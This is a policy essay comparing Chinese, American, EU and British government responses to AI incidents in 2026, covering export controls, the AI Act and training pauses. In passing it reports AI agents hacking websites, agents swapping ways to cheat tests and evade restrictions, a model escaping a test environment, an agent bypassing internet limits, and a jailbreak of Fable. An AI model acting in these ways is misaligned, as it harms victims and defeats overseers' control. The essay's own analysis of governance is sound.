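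The British government's language grew stronger over time. In early August, Narayan said he would consider regulation if it became the right way to protect the public, according to ITPro's *Reports*. Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in an NCSC statement that detecting incidents after they happened would not be enough. By October, after an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government website, Narayan called a breach of Britain's own defences "likely, if not inevitable", according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected that his plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

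Chinese state media covered the story within days, but largely as good news about China. Hugging Face had used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack after leading American models refused to help. On 23 July, *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) quoted experts who saw this as evidence for China's open approach to AI, a policy that long predated the incident. Xinhua wrote that the model had "saved the day", but ChinaTalk's review of the evidence suggests that Hugging Face mostly used it to investigate the attack afterwards, not to stop it.

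More serious coverage followed. A Beijing Review commentary published on 3 August, *Who's watching the machines?* (2026), described the incident as exposing a fault line in AI security governance. On 29 August a newspaper run by the Ministry of Science and Technology published a sober, technical account that proposed no policy. The first comment by a senior official seems to have been Wang Lihong's on 1 September, six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Later that month the Ministry of State Security said the agents on the German wiki had posted more than 10,000 messages, exchanging ways to cheat on tests and get around restrictions. It criticised the companies for not disclosing this promptly, according to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website*.

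Six weeks is long compared with two days in Washington, ten days in Brussels and about two weeks in London. But officials may have discussed the matter privately much earlier, and they had less reason to comment quickly because both companies were American, neither offered its models in China, and no Chinese victim was publicly known.

### Comparing official and expert statements

Reactions to one incident can reflect a passing mood, so comparing policy documents is a useful check. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks mentioned and remedies proposed in more than 40 Chinese and American documents from governments and companies, analysed in their original languages. It finds strong or moderate overlap in several areas, including worries about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems, and support for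 giving many groups a say in governance.

This suggests that the two countries can discuss AI safety in similar terms. But it is weak evidence of how alarmed either government is, because a document can mention a risk even if no one plans to spend money on it or delay a model. The overlaps above also concern fairly ordinary problems.

Chinese and American documents about extreme risks also overlap. Zhang and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 covers weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' control, all of which also appear in China's AI Safety Governance Framework. The main difference is that SB 53 is legally binding on developers, while the Chinese framework is only advisory. The United States has no equivalent federal law, however, so this difference applies to California rather than the whole country.

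Experts have gone further than governments. In September 2024, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Hongjiang joined foreign colleagues in calling for government institutions to prepare for AI emergencies. But people who sign such statements are self-selected and may not represent their profession. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to encounter the risks that American companies are debating. According to The Korea Times, he said Chinese developers may need to speed up before they can "also feel the risks".

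An older comparison of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2022) may help explain why official texts sound so similar. According to *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), it found that all four countries presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, and as something the state had to lead. Such promises can make it hard for governments to change course, because large investments create pressure for returns. This gives leaders in very different systems a similar reason to play down bad news.

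### How much the political system explains

The political system most clearly affects open disagreement. A former Trump adviser and Democrats in Congress publicly criticised the administration, and a legal group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. All of them could demand information or publish their own. Chinese commentators wrote frankly about OpenAI's failures, but there is no comparable public argument over whether Beijing is doing enough about Chinese models. Because much more of the American alarm is visible, foreign observers will tend to overestimate it relative to Chinese alarm.

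The political system probably also affects how accidents at home become known. According to Reuters, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past AISI's test environment. The Korea Times attributes a similar finding to the American company Frontier Security, so there may have been two tests. Either way, the news came from abroad. This fits the SARS pattern but is weak evidence of a cover-up, because nobody has shown that Chinese officials knew first and hid it.

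How worried leaders sound is much less closely related to their political system. Trump spoke of a "hoax", and China's foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering" in the same month. Trump answers to voters and China's government does not, but both governments want to win the AI race and suspect that calls for caution would help a rival. The EU and the UK took the incidents more seriously in public. Both depend heavily on American models, so they share the danger but would lose less if American developers slowed down. Four governments are too few to support a firm conclusion, and Trump's personality may explain part of his reaction.

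Where an incident happens also affects how much it alarms a government. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, argues that China will not take meaningful action until it sees AI safety as a domestic priority, and compares the situation with Chinese climate policy a decade ago. The summer's incidents could not make it one, since Beijing could treat them as an American failure and even take credit for helping. If a Chinese company's AI agents broke into a Chinese bank, the victims would be domestic and officials would have jurisdiction over the company.

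## What governments do once alarmed

The US took the fastest known government action against a frontier model in 2026. On 12 June its Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to all foreign nationals, and within hours nobody anywhere could use either. The Chinese government is not publicly known to have done this to a Chinese model. The European Commission has clearer legal powers than the US government, but by early December it had apparently used them only to ask questions. Britain had no power to withdraw a model on safety grounds.

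### How Washington switched off Fable

The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export something. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the department had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

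Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner (reportedly Amazon) had found one that made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. Outsiders can't easily judge who was right, because the government never published its evidence.

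The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter restricted every foreign national, yet cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including China and Russia. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Neither provision settles whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. The user never sees the weights or source code, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

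The department could reply that a foreign rival can use distillation, training its own model on huge numbers of the original model's answers. According to the essay, that argument would probably fail, because the same rules let companies give finished software to foreigners in the United States, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Washington claimed more power here than MOFCOM has proposed for itself, since the Chinese draft does not restrict API access.

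A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June. The export control statute exempts such decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies, so challengers mostly have to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

The department soon began easing the controls, first letting approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos, according to Tech Policy Press. On 30 June, after 18 days, it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Neither side explained what technical changes had led to the reversal, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

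Ten days before the letter, Trump had chosen a voluntary approach, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. In an executive order on 2 June, he told agencies to build a system in which developers could show the government their models up to 30 days before release. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that companies now knew there were "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part, according to S&P Global (2026). OpenAI had already agreed to a government request to limit GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at first. This resembles the informal pressure that outsiders suspect in China, but OpenAI made the request public and said such oversight should not become the norm.

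### Promises, an inquiry and state laws

The other American measures are slower and milder. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for advanced AI. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary and sets no legal penalty for companies that ignore it.

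The next day an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating AI developers across the industry. The commission can demand documents and sue over unfair or deceptive practices, but it cannot license models. Its power to sue might give the accord some force, because a company that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it could be accused of misleading the public.

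California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest of them must publish and follow a safety framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. These sums are small for companies with billions in revenue, and neither law lets the state forbid a company to train or release a model. The laws mainly make companies disclose more information.

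### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can first demand information from a developer, then test the model itself if the answers are inadequate, and finally require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, for inadequate safeguards, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

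The Commission's AI Office took the first step within a month by sending requests for information. Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August, but *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, gives 24 August. Mätzler represents companies that deal with the office. Some requests concerned safety, while others, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data.

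On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the summer's incidents, including how many had happened and which had affected Europe, and formal investigations could follow. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the two companies had reported incidents as required, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

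Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, say its exemption for research and testing leaves Europeans unprotected, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. A Commission official replied that the Act does not apply during testing but does once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says this broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

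The Commission learns about some large training runs early but has no clear power to stop them. A developer must notify it within two weeks of knowing that a model will need more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian and Chinese figure.

The EU also has limited capacity to investigate. The AI Office has about 125 staff, and the EU waited months to test Mythos because of the American order on that model. Virkkunen has said that a company should not put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous, but she has not publicly ordered any company to comply.

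### Testing without a law in Britain

Britain's AISI helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch, according to Anthropic, so Britain knew a good deal about the model. But it had no say when Washington ordered the shutdown, and British customers lost access along with everyone else.

AISI's main influence comes from what it tells developers and what it publishes. A developer may fix a flaw to avoid embarrassment, and other governments can use AISI's findings, including the one on Moonshot's Kimi K3. British ministers have one firmer power, similar to the NDRC's. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, they can block or undo the takeover of an AI company, but that would not help them against a dangerous American or Chinese model.

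### The four systems side by side

The table shows the position in early December 2026. The times run from the first public warning or disclosure to the first measure.

| | China | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest legal power | Removing public services; blocking exports and foreign takeovers | Export order to one company | Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model; fines | Blocking takeovers; none over models as such |
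| Training or only release | Release and transfer; some duties on training data | Access and transfer | Release; reach into testing disputed | Neither |
| Time from alarm to action | About 5 weeks for OpenClaw; 8½ months for the chatbot rules | Days for Fable | About 5 weeks to first requests; 15 weeks to questions about the incidents | No binding action on the 2026 incidents |
| Who can contest it | The company, in principle; foreign investment security reviews are final | The company or a customer, on narrow grounds | The company, in EU courts | Parties to a takeover, in court |
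| How easily reversed | Easily for a rule; hard once a sale is undone | Very easily; Fable took 18 days | By the Commission or a court | Ministers can revoke a takeover order |
| What is published | Rules and approvals, but few refusals | State-law reports; export letters normally stay secret | That requests went out, but not the answers | Many test findings |

The times are only a rough guide because the measures differ so much. A letter to one company takes less work than a rule for a whole industry, and a request for information does not restrict anything. The American entry on publication also understates what the public learned, because Anthropic announced the order the day it arrived and Bloomberg published the letter four days later.

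### Can an authoritarian state stop AI faster?

Many people assume China could stop AI development faster than a democracy because its leaders don't face hostile courts, an opposition or a free press. The campaign against internet companies supports this, since nobody could effectively resist the sudden suspension of Ant's listing.

The Fable case shows that a democracy can act just as fast when an official already has the power. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control the administration's "fastest and least answerable" instrument. The Commerce Department did not need formal approval from other departments, Congress or a judge. In an emergency, speed may depend mainly on whether an agency can act alone, and China and the United States each have some agencies that can and some that cannot.

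A government's options also depend on who holds a model's weights. Fable's weights were on computers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off, so the company could withdraw the model within hours. Chinese developers publish the weights of most of their best models, and Beijing could not recall the copies of K3.1 Pro. A model already in use is therefore often harder for the Chinese government to withdraw than for the US government.

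Beijing's advantage is more plausible for training. No agency in either country clearly has the legal power to halt a training run, but an informal order from the Party leadership would probably be enough in China. An American developer could challenge such an order in court and in the press. China could probably also keep a restriction in place for longer. In the United States, members of Congress from both parties questioned the export bureau's approach in July, and the administration had reason to end the Fable ban quickly because a long one could have shaken confidence in American AI. By contrast, China's campaign against internet companies lasted about two years despite its enormous cost.

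Acting quickly helps only if officials know what is happening, and bad news spreads more freely in the United States than in China. Even so, American officials seem to have ordered the Fable shutdown within days of learning about a jailbreak whose seriousness remains disputed. A government that acts on a single tip risks acting on wrong information.

Officials also need experts who can evaluate the tip. Kessler said his bureau relied on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing centre, for technical assessments. AISI and the AI Office each have more than 100 staff. China has capable testers, such as those at CAICT, but its association of AI safety institutes apparently had no staff of its own in mid-2025. Beijing could call in experts from companies and universities in an emergency, but many of them would depend on the developers they were judging.

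A government's willingness to intervene probably matters most. According to Rozenshtein, Washington reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber skills, and the Pentagon had already fallen out with Anthropic. That makes it harder to tell how much the danger itself motivated the US order. Beijing has acted firmly to keep Manus out of American hands, but it let Moonshot publish a model with strong hacking skills. China's leadership could probably stop a frontier project quickly, but nothing it has done so far shows that it would want to for safety reasons.

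### When companies pause themselves

The only publicly known safety pauses in frontier training in 2026 came from American companies. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (a form of post-training) on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause other training of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters.

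These pauses went further than anything a Chinese developer has announced. DeepSeek's policy, Moonshot's data filtering and Alibaba's decision to withhold its weights all affect what the public can get, but none is a promise to stop training. Chinese companies may have had fewer serious incidents, or may not have disclosed them. They also have less to gain from a public pause because they face no congressional hearings, and a lost month of training is hard to make up when chips are scarce.

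A company's pause can be more precise than a state order, because its engineers know which run is dangerous and can stop it without shutting down a service used by millions. However, the company decides when the danger has passed, and outsiders can't easily check that it stopped. Each of the American pauses also came after incidents had happened. Voluntary restraint doesn't help when the government and the company disagree about whether there is a serious problem, as they did in the Fable case, on Sacks's account.

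Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea, as did Elon Musk. They are rivals, so each would presumably want proof that the others had slowed down. They would also want to know what Chinese developers were doing.

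### Does a rival's progress rule out restraint?

A common argument in both countries is that slowing down would only let the other side win. Americans who make it say that if American developers pause, Chinese developers will catch up, and the world will get the same dangerous technology from a government that Americans trust less. Chinese officials can make the same argument about the United States. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a version of the American argument in November. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

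A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a six-month pause would cut the chance of a serious accident in a country's own laboratories from 10 to 6 per cent, but raise the chance that its rival takes the lead from 20 to 35 per cent. If an accident would cost A and losing the lead would cost L, the pause is worthwhile only if

0.04 × A > 0.15 × L

so an accident would have to be at least 3.75 times as bad as losing the lead. If the rival paused too, the chance of losing the lead would stay at 20 per cent, and the only remaining cost would be six months' delay in the benefits of AI. The argument is therefore strong against a long pause by one country alone and much weaker against a pause by both.

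Even a country that pauses alone may lose less than the argument assumes. A country with a comfortable lead can give up a few weeks at little risk. Many precautions, such as testing an agent before connecting it to the internet, take much less than six months. Leads in AI are also short, as Abiri points out, which reduces L because a country gains little from taking a lead it may lose within a year.

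The calculation also leaves out accidents in the rival's laboratories. A model that escaped in either China or the United States could damage the other country's networks. If one country's haste makes the other hurry too, the risk of an accident grows in both. A government that considers only its own laboratories will underestimate what it gains from slowing the race.

In 2026, each side's actions affected the other's choices. Foreign customers learned from the shutdown of Fable that Washington could cut them off overnight. The Japanese developer Sakana soon advertised a model "without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare. CEPA, a US think tank on transatlantic affairs, concluded that the shutdown order had hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. Open Chinese models are an obvious choice for customers who want a model nobody can switch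 off, so the American restriction gave Beijing more reason not to limit open release.

Washington's chip controls slow Chinese developers, which should make it easier for American companies to pause. But the controls also give Beijing another reason not to slow its developers further, and they make Chinese officials suspect that American warnings about safety are meant to hold China back. Publishing Chinese models also has a drawback for Beijing, because when hackers use those models in attacks, American officials can cite this as a reason to race ahead.

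### The US–China dialogue

Talks between the two governments are the most direct answer to the argument from rivalry, because they could eventually let both sides slow down together. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The next exchange was due in November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two official texts are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology, which is "super intelligence" in the White House version and "AI" in the State Council version, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

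In a November speech, Bessent said he expected the two sides to warn each other promptly about serious incidents and to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Exchanging testing methods could matter for Chinese models. In July, officials in Beijing were reportedly considering stricter review before launch, and discussing American methods might help them design it. But Bessent was describing Washington's hopes and did not claim that China had promised to test anything.

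A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning. A government that reports an escaped model admits a failure and may reveal what the model can do, so it will probably report one only if the other side is likely to find out anyway or if it needs help shutting down copies on foreign servers.

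The US-China military hotline is a discouraging precedent. Beijing suspended it in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but contacts remained limited, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss better crisis communication. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an AI emergency, which seems right given the hotline's record.

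Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved. Xinhua's more general account quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a wider agreement on AI safety but gives no terms, so it deserves caution until either government confirms it.

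The military promise covers how armies use AI and does not require anyone to test or delay a commercial model. On the day of the meeting, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). That leaves little room for a joint limit on training, which both sides would have to verify. A modest agreement on incidents is more realistic. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If they named an office on each side and agreed on which incidents to report, the channel could start working before either country accepted any limit on its models.
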